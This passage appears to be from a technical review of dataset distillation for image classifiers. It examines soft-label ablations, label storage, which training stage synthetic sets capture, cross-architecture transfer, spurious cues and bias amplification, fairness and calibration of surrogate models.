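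Trajectory matching has not shown this advantage with larger networks. When Dey and colleagues used it with a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, the objective stayed at about 0.999 (1 means no progress towards the target weights) for every set they tried. The objective therefore could not distinguish good sets from bad ones, and 10,000 rounds of optimisation with DATM barely changed the loss or the accuracy.

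For ImageNet-1K, Dey and colleagues built CA2D, which assembles RDED-style images from photographs of suitable difficulty. With hard labels, CA2D scored 15.3% at 10 IPC and 41.7% at 50 IPC, compared with 12.6% and 40.2% for their best coreset method. At 100 IPC, the same coreset method led with 47.4% to CA2D's 46.3%. CA2D's advantage at the two smaller sizes is modest, and its images are made from pieces of real photographs.

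Soft labels are still legitimate. If someone claims that a file of images and labels is enough to rebuild a model, it doesn't matter whether the useful information is in the images or the labels. Soft labels may even be desirable if the original model produces them, because they can pass on some of its mistakes, as in the experiments of Mason-Williams and colleagues.

However, the claim has to match the images and labels used. Labels from four different teachers push the surrogate towards a blend of four networks, so they summarise any one network poorly. Good results from images and labels together are also not evidence that the images alone show what the original model learned.

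A method can also put this information into the labels without a teacher. Qin and colleagues froze a set of random photographs and optimised only their labels, so that a surrogate model trained on the photographs and labels would do well on the full dataset. The resulting labels closely resembled those of a partly trained teacher, so the same question arises for any set with optimised soft labels.

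### The ablation to ask for

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. Anyone judging a synthetic set with soft labels should ask for two ablations and for how much storage the labels take.

One ablation puts the same kind of labels on random real photographs. The same teacher should label the photographs afresh, because a label made for one image would not fit another, with the same augmentation and number of labels per image. If the method optimised its labels, the new labels should be optimised in the same way. There should be as many photographs as synthetic images, and the surrogate should train for equally long on both sets, because with abundant soft labels the length of training largely determines accuracy.

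The other ablation keeps the synthetic images and replaces their soft labels with hard ones. It requires a new learning rate search, which *DD-Ranking* includes, because a rate that suits soft labels may be wrong for hard ones. A low score shows that training on the images achieves little without the soft labels, but it doesn't refute a claim about the images and soft labels together.

Adding random photographs with hard labels to these tests separates the effect of the images from that of the labels. In Dey and colleagues' results at 50 images per class, training on RDED's images gives a score 10 points higher than training on random photographs when both have hard labels, but 3.7 points lower when both get a new soft label for each view. Switching from hard to soft labels adds 29.6 points for the random photographs and 15.9 for RDED's images.

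These figures all measure accuracy. To support a claim about one original model, the comparison should also report how often the surrogates' predictions match that model's. If surrogates trained on random photographs with the original model's labels match it as often as those trained on the synthetic images, the synthetic images have added nothing to the summary.

The storage count matters because the labels can take up much more space than the images. *Are Large-scale Soft Labels Necessary for Large-scale Dataset Distillation?* (Xiao and He, 2024) reports that the labels for a distilled ImageNet-1K are over 30 times the size of the images. At 200 images per class, the labels take 113 GB, which is about what 200,000 images would need with 300 labels each, 1,000 probabilities per label and two bytes per probability. Hard labels for the same images would fit in 250 kilobytes. *Hard Labels In!*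 (Cui, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, with 750 MB of images and 28.33 GB of labels. Those labels are roughly 600 times the size of a ResNet-18, whose weights number about 11.7 million and take less than 50 MB.

Using fewer labels usually lowers accuracy. When Xiao and He kept one label in 40 for SRe2L's images at 50 IPC on Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell from 41.1% to 29.8%. They attribute the need for so many labels to SRe2L's images of a class resembling each other more than real photographs do, so that the surrogate depends on many differently labelled views for variety. By making the images more varied, they reduced the 113 GB of labels to 2.8 GB with a small gain in accuracy.

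Cui and colleagues explain why a few labels per image can mislead. A crop that shows only part of a cat may look like a rabbit to the teacher. If an image has s labelled crops, the expected squared distance between their average label and the hard label is

‖p̄ − e‖² + Tr(Σ)/s

where p̄ is the teacher's average label over all possible crops, e is the hard label, and Tr(Σ) measures how much the teacher's label varies from crop to crop. The second term is small with 300 crops but 100 times larger with three. They compensate by training on soft labels, then hard labels, then soft labels again. This gave 42.7% accuracy on ImageNet-1K with 285 MB of soft labels, 9 points more than Xiao and He's method.

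A surrogate can also train without stored labels if the teacher labels each view during training. The storage count should then include the teacher's weights, and if the teacher is the original model, the summary contains the model it is supposed to summarise.

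## Which stage of training the synthetic set records

A network's predictions change throughout training, so a synthetic set could reproduce an early version of the original model instead of the finished one. Yang and colleagues tested this in three experiments on CIFAR-10, using a three-layer convolutional network and sets of 100 synthetic images, ten per class. The sets came from distribution matching, gradient matching, trajectory matching and back-propagation through time (BPTT), a form of performance matching that differentiates back through many training steps.

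### Agreement with early-stopped models

A surrogate that is less accurate than the original model could resemble either a network trained on only a few photographs or an early-stopped model, whose training on the full dataset ended well before completion. Yang and colleagues compared each surrogate with both kinds of network at nearly equal accuracy and counted the test images on which the two predicted the same class.

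The subset-trained networks came from the pool of 520 described earlier, and each had trained for 100 epochs. The early-stopped models trained on the full training set and stopped when their accuracy was closest to the surrogate's. They stopped after 35 iterations (weight updates) for gradient matching, 40 for distribution matching, 90 for trajectory matching and 130 for BPTT. One epoch is about 200 iterations, so none of these models had completed one pass through the data. The model that stopped at iteration 35 had seen roughly 9,000 of the 50,000 photographs.

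For all four methods, the surrogate agreed more often with the early-stopped models than with the subset-trained ones. The plotted counts are clearly separated, but the paper doesn't give the numbers.

Subset-trained networks might agree poorly with any other network, not just the surrogate, because each has learned from different photographs. To check this, Yang and colleagues measure in an appendix how well the subset-trained networks agree with each other. For each one, they fit a normal distribution to its agreement counts with the others, then calculate the probability of a count as low as its count with the surrogate. For example, if a network agreed with the others on 5,000 test images on average, with a standard deviation of 100, and with the surrogate on 4,700, the probability of a count that low would be about 0.1%.

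These probabilities were very low for the subset-trained networks and much higher when Yang and colleagues repeated the procedure with early-stopped models. The surrogate is therefore an outlier among the subset-trained networks but could plausibly belong to the early-stopped group. The calculation relies on the counts being normally distributed. A statistical test found no significant departure from normality, but it could easily have missed one with only 20 to 30 subset-trained networks per comparison.

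The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, though the Tiny ImageNet result covers only distribution matching and trajectory matching because the other two methods failed to produce a usable set. It also appeared with two stronger distillation methods, IDC and FreD. Yang and colleagues also trained 300 networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits what a network can learn. The surrogates still agreed more with the early-stopped models than with these networks, so they don't simply resemble any network whose learning has been limited.

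These counts don't measure the network's confidence. When a network trains on the distribution-matching images, its predicted classes barely change after iteration 50, but its loss on real test images keeps rising because it becomes more confident in its wrong answers. Its probabilities could therefore differ a lot from those of an early-stopped model that picks the same classes.

### When a network learns to recognise the images

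In the second experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a network on real photographs for 300 iterations. After each iteration they measured its accuracy on real test photographs and on each of the four synthetic sets. By iteration 150 it classified all the BPTT and trajectory-matching images correctly, and its accuracy on the other two sets was fluctuating between about 70% and 80%. Its accuracy on the synthetic sets did not improve after that, while its accuracy on real photographs was still rising. Yang and colleagues conclude that what the network learned after iteration 150 was not relevant to the synthetic images.

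The plateau for BPTT and trajectory matching is partly a ceiling effect, since accuracy can't rise above 100%. A set of 100 easy real photographs might show the same plateau. The other two sets are more informative, because 20 to 30 images in each were still misclassified and further training on real data didn't help.

### The curvature of the loss

The third experiment measures how much a network still has to learn from each set, using the curvature of the loss on that set's images. Curvature is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. With a single weight w and a loss of c × w², the slope is 2cw and the curvature, or second derivative, is 2c. A network with many weights has a table of second derivatives, one for each pair of weights, called the Hessian. Yang and colleagues summarise it by its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the curvatures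 along the Hessian's main directions.

A trace near zero can mean that the landscape is flat or that the network is at a saddle point, where the landscape curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so that curvatures of +5 and −5, for example, cancel out. Yang and colleagues also examined the curvatures along individual directions to tell these cases apart.

They again trained a network on real photographs for 300 iterations and tracked the trace for each synthetic set. For BPTT and trajectory matching, the network started near a saddle point. Between about iterations 50 and 150, the curvature rose above that for the real training data. They interpret this rise as the network rapidly learning what the synthetic images contain. The curvature then fell, leaving the network in a flat region where further training on the synthetic images would hardly change its weights.

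The results for distribution matching and gradient matching are inconclusive, because the trace fluctuated greatly and never settled. High curvature late in training might mean that the network could still learn something useful from the images, or only that they contained noise. To find out, Yang and colleagues trained the network for 300 iterations on real data, then for another 300 on each synthetic set. The extra training lowered its accuracy on real photographs by 5% to 7% with distribution matching and gradient matching, and raised it by less than 2% with BPTT and trajectory matching.

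The flat region is not fully independent of the second experiment. With cross-entropy loss and two classes, the curvature with respect to the network's raw score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability it gives the correct class. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The loss on the BPTT images will therefore be flat for a network that already classifies them confidently, regardless of how useful they would be for training a new network. The extra training shows, more practically, that these images can't take a network much further than 1.5 epochs of real data already had.

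Synthetic sets with more images record a longer stretch of training. With 1 image per class, the curvature for BPTT peaked at around iteration 50. With 50 images per class, it peaked after iteration 100 and declined more gradually. Trajectory matching showed the same pattern.

### What such a set may leave out

If a synthetic set mostly records early training, it may omit what the original model learned late. *Towards Lossless Dataset Distillation via Difficulty-Aligned Trajectory Matching* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work showing that networks typically learn easy patterns before hard ones. Networks also tend to memorise errors late, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes an algorithm that uses a form of early stopping to keep a network from memorising wrong labels. A surrogate that resembles an early-stopped model would therefore probably not have learned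 the mislabelled photographs that the original memorised, or the unusual members of each class. This is an inference from how networks learn, and none of Yang and colleagues' three experiments tests it.

The most direct evidence about difficult examples comes from the experiments in which Xu and colleagues removed real photographs before distillation. For CIFAR-10, the table gives the largest share they could remove without lowering the surrogate's accuracy, either at random or starting with the photographs that networks predict worst:

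| Method | 1 IPC, random | 1 IPC, hardest first | 10 IPC, random | 10 IPC, hardest first | 50 IPC, random | 50 IPC, hardest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 90% | 99.5% | 70% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Distribution matching | 85% | 99.5% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Trajectory matching | 60% | 60% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

At one synthetic image per class (1 IPC), gradient matching and distribution matching needed only the easiest 250 of the 50,000 photographs. On Tiny ImageNet at 10 IPC, discarding some of the data raised accuracy with distribution matching by 4.6 points, to 17.5%.

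The evidence is mixed for larger sets. At 10 images per class (IPC), gradient matching could lose 70% of the photographs if they were removed at random but only 30% if the hardest were removed first, so the hard photographs contributed something. At 50 IPC, it could lose more if the hardest were removed first than if they were removed at random. Trajectory matching depended on more of the data at every size, and at 1 IPC, removing the hardest photographs first was no different from removing photographs at random.

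All these figures measure overall accuracy. They don't show whether a surrogate handles hard photographs as the original model does. They also don't include separate results for rare or memorised examples, and direct evidence on those seems to be missing.

### Matching later training

The preference for early training is partly a design choice. *Accelerating Dataset Distillation via Model Augmentation* (2022) reports that gradient and parameter matching are more efficient when they use networks from early in training. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *Data Distillation Can Be Like Vodka* that on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, IDC matches only the first four epochs of a 200-epoch training run, and the original trajectory-matching method only the first 15. They say matching longer stretches is computationally difficult and doesn't produce good images.

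Guo and colleagues tested how the choice of training stage affects trajectory matching. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs, then made synthetic sets of several sizes by matching the first 20 epochs, the last 20 or all 40. Early epochs worked better for small sets and late epochs for large ones. With the largest sets, matching early epochs made the images steadily worse as the optimisation went on, and matching all 40 was not a good compromise. They argue that a small set does best by covering the common, easy cases, while a large set has room for unusual ones. If a large set is optimised to match only easy patterns, its images drift towards the average of their class.

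Their method, DATM, therefore sets both a lower and an upper limit on the epochs it matches and moves both later for larger sets. The upper limit starts low and rises during the optimisation, so that the images take on easy patterns before hard ones. With enough images, the surrogates were as accurate as networks trained on the full data:

| Dataset | IPC | Share of the full dataset | Random photographs | DATM | Full dataset |
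|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 20% | 78.4% | 85.5% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20% | 42.8% | 57.5% | 56.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50 | 10% | 15.0% | 39.7% | 37.6% |

Guo and colleagues call this "lossless", but the claim covers only accuracy and holds only for the network design used to make the set. On CIFAR-10, two models with accuracies of 85.5% and 84.8% could give the same answer on anywhere from 70.3% to 99.3% of test images.

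Each of these sets contains 10,000 images, far too many to read as a summary. The images also stay close to the real photographs the optimisation started from, because hard patterns change them only slightly. DATM starts only from photographs that a network trained on the full data classifies correctly, which excludes the cases that network gets wrong.

DATM's optimised soft labels account for much of the gain. On CIFAR-100 at 50 IPC, accuracy was 48.5% without choosing the training stage or optimising the soft labels. Choosing the stage alone raised it to 50.8%, optimising the soft labels alone raised it to 53.0%, and doing both raised it to 55.0%. Dey and colleagues showed that DATM's lead over random photographs on Tiny ImageNet nearly disappears when both have soft labels from the same teacher.

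*The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), a survey, describes a later refinement of DATM for harder datasets. It also reports that EDF, a later related method, achieves lossless performance on some subsets of ImageNet-1K.

### A separate set for each phase

Chen, Yang and colleagues argue that no single synthetic set can represent all of training, because the way a network learns changes too much along the way. Their progressive dataset distillation makes a series of small sets:

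1. Make a first set that matches the early phase of training on the full data.
2. Train a network on that set.
3. From the resulting weights, make a second set so that the two sets together match the next phase. The first set stays fixed.
4. Train on both sets, and continue in the same way for as many phases as needed.

A new surrogate then trains on the first set, next on the first and second together, and so on. Making the sets independently doesn't work well, because they would repeat each other's content and a network would forget the earlier sets while learning the later ones. In the later phases, the method can leave out real photographs that networks learn early and rarely forget, with little loss of accuracy.

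Chen and colleagues report improvements of up to 4.3% over the methods they build on. They reach 90% of the full-data accuracy with 5% as much data on CIFAR-10 and 8% as much on CIFAR-100. Kinoshita and colleagues' two-phase theorem uses a simplified version of this method, in which the network trains on each set in turn without returning to earlier ones.

Comparing the sets in such a series could show what a network learns at different times, but each later set contains only what the earlier ones lack, so it isn't a full record of its phase. Each phase also starts from weights trained on synthetic data, so the later sets describe how training on real data would continue from those weights, which may differ from how the original model's training continued.

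*Learnability-Guided Diffusion for Dataset Distillation* (2026) applies a similar idea to a diffusion model, generating images in five steps of 10 IPC according to what the network has already learned. Adding each new set of images raised the training loss by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.06 for images from a standard diffusion model. The new images therefore contained more that the network had not yet learned. Going from 40 to 50 IPC still added 6.4 points of accuracy, while the same increase with the standard model added 0.4.

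### Labels from an early or a late teacher

Soft labels also come from a particular stage of training, that of the teacher checkpoint chosen to produce them. Wang and colleagues, who developed InfoUtil, tested the effect of this choice on ImageWoof, a subset of ImageNet containing ten dog breeds. With one image per class, labels from a teacher at its tenth epoch trained a more accurate surrogate than labels from the fully trained teacher. With 10 and 50 images per class, the fully trained teacher's labels worked better. They credit Qin and colleagues with a similar earlier finding.

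They attribute this to early labels spreading probability over more classes. For a photograph of a beagle, a half-trained teacher might give 45% to beagle and divide the rest among similar-looking breeds, while a fully trained one might give 98% to beagle. With only ten images, the extra information about other breeds is more useful than precision.

This creates a conflict for anyone who wants a set small enough to inspect. At one image per class, the labels that give the best accuracy come from a partly trained network, and Guo and colleagues also found that small sets do best with early trajectories. Using the finished model's labels would probably reduce accuracy somewhat, and it isn't known whether it would improve agreement with that model.

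### Testing the newer methods

Yang and colleagues tested agreement for IDC and FreD, but nobody appears to have published the same experiments on DATM, progressive distillation or the teacher-based methods. The higher accuracy of these methods suggests that they capture more of late training, but it doesn't show that models trained on their synthetic sets make the same predictions as the original model late in its training.

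The agreement test would also need adapting. It compares a surrogate with an early-stopped model of the same accuracy, but if the surrogate is as accurate as the original model, the matching model is a fully trained one. A sharper version would use only the test images on which the original model's prediction changed late in training. Suppose the prediction changed on 1,200 images between the tenth epoch and the last. A surrogate that picks the final class on 300 of them and the tenth-epoch class on 800 has mostly reproduced the early model. Networks retrained on the full dataset would again set the upper limit for agreement.

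## What happens when the architecture, the data mix or the test data change

Distillation methods optimise a synthetic set for a surrogate that trains only on the synthetic images, has the same architecture as the network used to make them, and is tested on data resembling the original training data. A surrogate that matches the original model under these conditions may diverge from it when any of them changes.

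### Adding real photographs and clipping the pixels

Yang and colleagues tested whether synthetic images work as ordinary training data. They trained a network on ten synthetic CIFAR-10 images per class mixed with up to 250 randomly chosen real photographs per class. Adding 2 to 50 photographs per class could lower the network's accuracy, and adding more brought little benefit. Networks trained only on photographs improved considerably as the number rose from 10 to 260 per class. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and with the newer methods IDC and FreD.

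Adding 50 photographs per class would hardly change the original model, which has already trained on 5,000 per class. With Izzo and Zou's exact sets for linear regression, adding the same data to the synthetic and full sets would preserve the match between them. Part of the drop for deep networks may come from weighting. Each of the ten synthetic images per class stands in for 500 photographs, but in a simple mixture it counts no more than one photograph. Whatever the cause, adding a few real examples is not a reliable way to fix a synthetic set that lacks a rare case.

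Synthetic images are also sensitive to changes in their pixel values. The drop from 58% to 44% mentioned earlier came from clipping the BPTT images. A screen can't show values outside the normal range, so a person looking at the images doesn't see everything that the better surrogate trained on.

The shape of the loss may help explain this sensitivity. Training on the BPTT images brings a network to a flat region of the synthetic loss in fewer than 100 iterations, but the loss on real data curves sharply at the same weights. A small change in the weights could therefore alter the network's performance on real photographs while barely affecting its loss on the synthetic images.

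### Moving to another network

Yang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that images distilled with one architecture are poor training data for another. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* has the most detailed results on transfer. In it, Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann used linear gradient matching to make one image per class. The original model and the surrogate are both linear probes on the same fixed network, so the synthetic images only have to train the final classifier.

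The experiments used four networks that had learned general visual features without class labels. CLIP learned from images paired with text, DINO-v2 and MoCo-v3 learned from images alone, and EVA-02 used a hybrid approach. All four share the same basic design, a mid-sized vision transformer called ViT-B, so switching between them changes the learned features much more than the architecture.

On ImageNet-1K, a DINO-v2 probe trained on 1,000 synthetic images reached 75.0% accuracy, compared with 83.0% for one trained on all 1.3 million photographs. Much of the synthetic set's accuracy comes from DINO-v2's existing features, since training on one random photograph per class gave 50.3%, and using the photograph closest to each class's average features gave 69.5%.

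How close the surrogate's accuracy comes to the original's depends heavily on the dataset and the network:

| Dataset | DINO-v2, synthetic | DINO-v2, full data | MoCo-v3, synthetic | MoCo-v3, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 91.5% | 95.2% | 83.4% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-1K | 75.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% | 76.5% |
| Stanford Dogs, 120 breeds | 83.0% | 88.6% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| CUB-200, 200 bird species | 86.0% | 90.2% | 42.5% | 43.7% |
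| Flowers-102 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 56.4% | 82.2% |
| Food-101 | 83.7% | 92.7% | 31.6% | 78.3% |

For MoCo-v3, the gap is 1.2 points on birds and 46.7 points on food. A good result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of a good result on another, even with the same network and distillation method.

The synthetic images outperform real photographs by the most on the dog and bird datasets, where the classes look alike. Averaged over the four networks, they beat the photographs closest to the class averages by 11.8 points on Stanford Dogs and 10.5 on CUB-200, against 8.2 on ImageNet-1K. Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann suggest that a single real photograph is less likely to show everything that separates one breed from 119 others. They also found that the features of synthetic images tend to lie at the edge of their class's cluster or outside it, perhaps because the images exaggerate what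 distinguishes the class.

The method can also distil images unlike those in the network's pre-training data. Using DINO-v1, an earlier network trained only on ImageNet, it produced one image for each of ten styles of art. The evidence is visual. The synthetic images look clearly different from the real artworks closest to them in DINO-v1's feature space, so the method did not simply copy those artworks.

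Distilling ImageNet-1K takes about 12 hours on four high-end graphics processors. *Efficient Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Models via Statistical Flow Matching* (2026) reports a method that is consistently more accurate and efficient than linear gradient matching, also using one image per class.

#### Transfer between the four networks

The next table shows ImageNet-100 results for probes trained on one network with images made using another. Each column is for a different network under the probe. The "most typical photograph" is the one closest to the class average in that network's features.

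| Training images, one per class | CLIP | DINO-v2 | EVA-02 | MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made with CLIP | 84.9% | 80.8% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| Made with DINO-v2 | 77.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Made with EVA-02 | 75.5% | 86.4% | 89.0% | 67.7% |
| Made with MoCo-v3 | 65.6% | 86.6% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| Most typical photograph | 77.1% | 86.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% |
| Random photograph | 56.6% | 74.8% | 64.5% | 61.4% |

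A MoCo-v3 probe trained on synthetic images made with CLIP reaches 61.6% accuracy, no better than with random photographs, compared with 83.4% when the images are made with MoCo-v3 itself. Most other pairs do much better, and Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann conclude that the images generalise well. But the synthetic images beat the most typical real photographs in only four of the twelve cross-network pairs, so they usually lose their advantage over well-chosen photographs when the network changes.

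Three parts of the method affect transfer. Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann removed each in turn and measured average accuracy on ImageNet-100:

| Version of the method | Same network | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.2% | 77.8% |
| Without the colour representation | 86.5% | 76.4% |
| Without the stack of resolutions | 85.7% | 67.1% |
| Without random crops, flips and noise | 68.6% | 33.3% |

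Random crops, flips and noise matter most for making the synthetic images work on other networks. Without them, the images give other networks 33.3% accuracy, about half of the 64.3% that random photographs give on average. Storing each image as a stack of resolutions makes little difference on the network used to create it but adds 10.7 points on the others. Images optimised as plain pixels fill up with fine patterns that work for the source network but are of little use to other networks.

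Better transfer to other networks can make a synthetic dataset a less faithful summary of a single model. The stack of resolutions suppresses fine patterns because other networks can't use them, but those patterns may be part of what the source model responds to. The versions made with and without the stack train the source network almost equally well but look quite different.

Synthetic images also transfer better between networks with similar features. To measure similarity, Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann found each image's nearest neighbours in one network's feature space and counted how many were also its nearest neighbours in the other's. To measure transfer, they took synthetic images made with one network, classified each ImageNet-1K test photograph by its nearest synthetic image in the other network's feature space, and normalised the accuracy. DINO-v2 and EVA-02 share 39% of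 neighbours, and images made with DINO-v2 scored 95.5 on EVA-02. CLIP and MoCo-v3 share 18%, and images made with CLIP scored 46.6 on MoCo-v3.

The paper calls the correlation between two networks' similarity and how well images transfer between them strong, but gives no coefficient. Its published figures imply a coefficient of about 0.83 over the twelve pairs. The evidence is thinner than that suggests, because the pairs come from only four networks and each similarity value appears twice, once for each direction. Transfer also depends on the direction. Images distilled using CLIP score 69.5 on DINO-v2, while those distilled using DINO-v2 score 77.2 on CLIP, even though the two networks share 21% of neighbours either way.

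#### Traces of the network that made the set

A synthetic set can also reveal which architecture was used to make it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Black Box into White Box*, showed this with an attack on five methods based on trajectory matching:

1. Make synthetic sets with every combination of the five methods and four architectures, 20 combinations in all.
2. Train a network on each set for 100 epochs and record its loss after each one. This gives a curve.
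3. Collect 500 curves for each combination and train a small classifier on 80% of them to name the combination.
4. Test the classifier on the remaining curves.

The classifier named both the method and the architecture correctly more than 75% of the time in most tests, whereas guessing would succeed 5% of the time. The number of images made no significant difference, but the sets were large, with 100 to 1,000 images per class in the CIFAR-10 tests. The classifier also only had to choose among 20 combinations it had been trained on.

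The result confirms that a synthetic set reflects the learning algorithm as well as the data, which is a much weaker claim than that it reveals what a particular model learned. Chen and colleagues argue that a surrogate with the right architecture is likely to have weights similar to the original model's. But their theorem concerns two datasets of equal size whose inputs differ slightly, with training starting from the same weights, so it doesn't cover a small synthetic set and a full dataset.

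### Test photographs with misleading backgrounds

Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann also tested their probes on Spawrious, a dataset of four dog breeds. Between training and testing, the background changes from forest to mountain for bulldogs, desert to forest for corgis, mountain to snow for dachshunds, and snow to desert for labradors. A classifier that relied only on backgrounds would get every test photograph wrong, while random guessing would get 25% right. Waterbirds is a similar dataset with two classes, land birds and water birds.

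| Test set and training images | CLIP | DINO-v2 | EVA-02 | MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spawrious, full data | 50.4% | 78.1% | 50.1% | 35.8% |
| Spawrious, synthetic | 43.1% | 80.8% | 36.5% | 32.7% |
| Spawrious, random photograph | 46.2% | 68.1% | 33.3% | 31.8% |
| Waterbirds, full data | 86.0% | 95.5% | 90.4% | 74.3% |
| Waterbirds, synthetic | 77.9% | 82.1% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| Waterbirds, random photograph | 71.9% | 57.1% | 59.8% | 67.4% |

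On Spawrious, the synthetic images made with DINO-v2 show recognisable, if abstract, dogs of the right breeds. Those made with MoCo-v3 show only the backgrounds clearly. This fits the original probes' accuracy, which is 78.1% for DINO-v2 and 35.8% for MoCo-v3. Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann conclude that MoCo-v3 seems to focus on the backgrounds.

The low score probably doesn't come from an inability to tell breeds apart, because a MoCo-v3 probe reaches 72.3% on the 120 breeds of Stanford Dogs. The probe can't depend on backgrounds alone either, or it would score close to zero.

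The conclusion that MoCo-v3 relies on backgrounds still rests on agreement between its distilled images and an accuracy figure. Nobody tested it directly by changing the backgrounds while keeping the dogs the same. Pasting each test dog onto all four backgrounds would show how often the original probe's answer follows the background. Distilling a version of Spawrious with shuffled backgrounds would be a useful control. If MoCo-v3's dogs were still unrecognisable, the unrecognisable dogs in the original distilled images would be weak evidence that the model relies on backgrounds.

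The surrogate's accuracy of 32.7% is close to the original probe's 35.8%, but random photographs give a similar 31.8%, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether the synthetic dataset faithfully summarises what the model learned. For EVA-02, the surrogate is 13.6 points below the original on Spawrious, compared with 5.1 points on ImageNet-100.

#### A possible one-class answer on Waterbirds

Three of the four Waterbirds surrogates have nearly the same accuracy (77.8%, 77.9% and 78.0%), even though the original probes range from 74.3% to 90.4%. The standard Waterbirds test set has 5,794 photographs, of which 4,510 show land birds, so a classifier that always answered "land bird" would score 77.8%.

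These three surrogates may be doing just that, or something close to it. The MoCo-v3 result is the most suspicious because it matches the figure exactly, with a reported variation between runs of 0.0 points. CLIP varies by 0.2 points and EVA-02 by 0.8, which would allow for a few other answers. DINO-v2's surrogate, at 82.1%, must have learned something more.

This is an inference from the accuracies, and Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann don't draw it. Counting how often each surrogate predicts each class would settle the question. So would reporting accuracy separately for the two classes, since a model that always predicts one class scores 100% on that class and 0% on the other. Their evaluation stops training once test accuracy hasn't improved for 50 epochs. This could favour models that always predict one class if learning about water birds at first loses more correct answers than it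 adds.

If the inference is right, the synthetic images' lead on Waterbirds is little evidence of learning. The MoCo-v3 surrogate would also be 3.5 points more accurate than the original probe without having learned to tell the two kinds of bird apart.

### Spurious cues and minority groups

A synthetic set can exaggerate a cue that the original model hardly relies on. In *Mitigating Bias in Dataset Distillation*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024) coloured MNIST digits so that 95% of each digit's training images shared a colour, such as red for zeros. They tested on digits whose colour was unrelated to their class. Networks trained on the full biased dataset were only about 4 points less accurate than networks trained on randomly coloured digits. After distillation to 10 images per class, the same bias lowered accuracy by more than 50 points with each of three methods (gradient, distribution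 and trajectory matching).

Two reasons have been suggested for the colour bias in the synthetic images. With so few images per class, all of them may show the usual colour. If the ten images were random draws, the chance of this would be about 60%. Networks also learn colour easily, so a method that rewards accuracy on the biased data will put colour into the images. Fashion photographs with misleading backgrounds gave similar results.

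The original model still classifies digits well when colour is no longer a cue, but only testing it on recoloured digits would show this. An inspector who saw ten red zeros might conclude that the model recognised zeros by their colour. The surrogate's behaviour would support that conclusion, because the surrogate does depend on colour.

The error can also go the other way. In a version of CIFAR-10 that linked each class to a type of corruption, such as blur or noise, the bias harmed networks trained on the full data more than it harmed surrogates. Cui and colleagues think distillation blends many images, so noise tends to cancel out. A synthetic set could then hide a weakness in the original model. *Exploring the Impact of Dataset Bias on Dataset Distillation* (2024) finds that bias harms the performance of synthetic sets in most cases, but not all.

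To reduce the amplification, Cui and colleagues train a model whose features pick up the biased cue, then weight each real image in inverse proportion to how crowded its neighbourhood is in that feature space. On coloured MNIST at 50 images per class, this raised the accuracy of distribution matching from 23.8% to 91.5%. Here the correction probably brings the surrogate closer to the original model. If the original did rely on colour, the same correction would remove the evidence of that reliance.

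#### Why small groups lose out

*Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* explains how matching averages can fail minority groups. Suppose that a method matches the average features of a class, and that the class contains several groups. With squared distance, the synthetic images' average settles at

Φ_S = Σ πₐ Φₐ

where πₐ is the share of the class that belongs to group a, and Φₐ is that group's average. If 90% of the class has an average of 0 and the other 10% has an average of 10, the target is 1. The synthetic set is then 1 unit away from the majority and 9 from the minority.

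Equal weights would move the target to 5, the same distance from both. With three groups, one can still be farther from the target than the others. If their averages are 0, 1 and 10, the equally weighted target is about 3.7, which is 6.3 units from the third group but only 3.7 and 2.7 from the first two. The damage therefore depends on how different the groups are as well as on their sizes.

The paper's method, COBRA, uses a barycentre, the point with the smallest total distance to the group averages, regardless of group size. With squared distance, the barycentre is the equally weighted mean of the group averages, 3.7 in this example, so in this simple setting COBRA can improve on balanced sampling only if it uses another distance.

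The paper measures unfairness as the largest difference between any two groups in a model's accuracy on a class. If a model recognises 90% of horses in colour photographs and 60% in grey ones, the difference is 30 percentage points. The paper reports that distillation widens such gaps and that COBRA substantially reduces them.

Making a surrogate fairer can make it less faithful. If the original model has a 10-point gap between two groups, a faithful surrogate should have about the same gap between the same groups. A synthetic set designed to shrink that gap may be better for training new models, but it would misrepresent the original model. Anyone checking a summary should therefore compare the two models' results group by group.

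### Confidence and resistance to attack

A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. Few studies seem to have measured surrogates' calibration directly, though Yang and colleagues observed growing overconfidence with distribution matching. Late in training, the surrogate's loss fell on the test images it classified correctly and rose on those it got wrong.

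The surrogate was right on fewer than half the images, so its higher confidence raised the overall loss. If a classifier is right half the time and its confidence rises from 60% to 99% on every image, its loss falls from 0.51 to 0.01 on the images it gets right, but rises from at least 0.92 to at least 4.6 on the rest. Its accuracy doesn't change, but anyone who relied on the surrogate to show where the original model is uncertain would be misled.

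Surrogates can also differ from the original model under adversarial attack, in which someone makes small changes to an image to cause a mistake. *DD-RobustBench* (2024) trains new networks on synthetic sets, attacks the test images and measures how much accuracy remains. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* reports that *DD-RobustBench* found surrogates trained on few images per class could be more robust than networks trained on the original data, but became less robust as that number grew. *BEARD* (2024), another benchmark, also found that robustness fell with more images per class.

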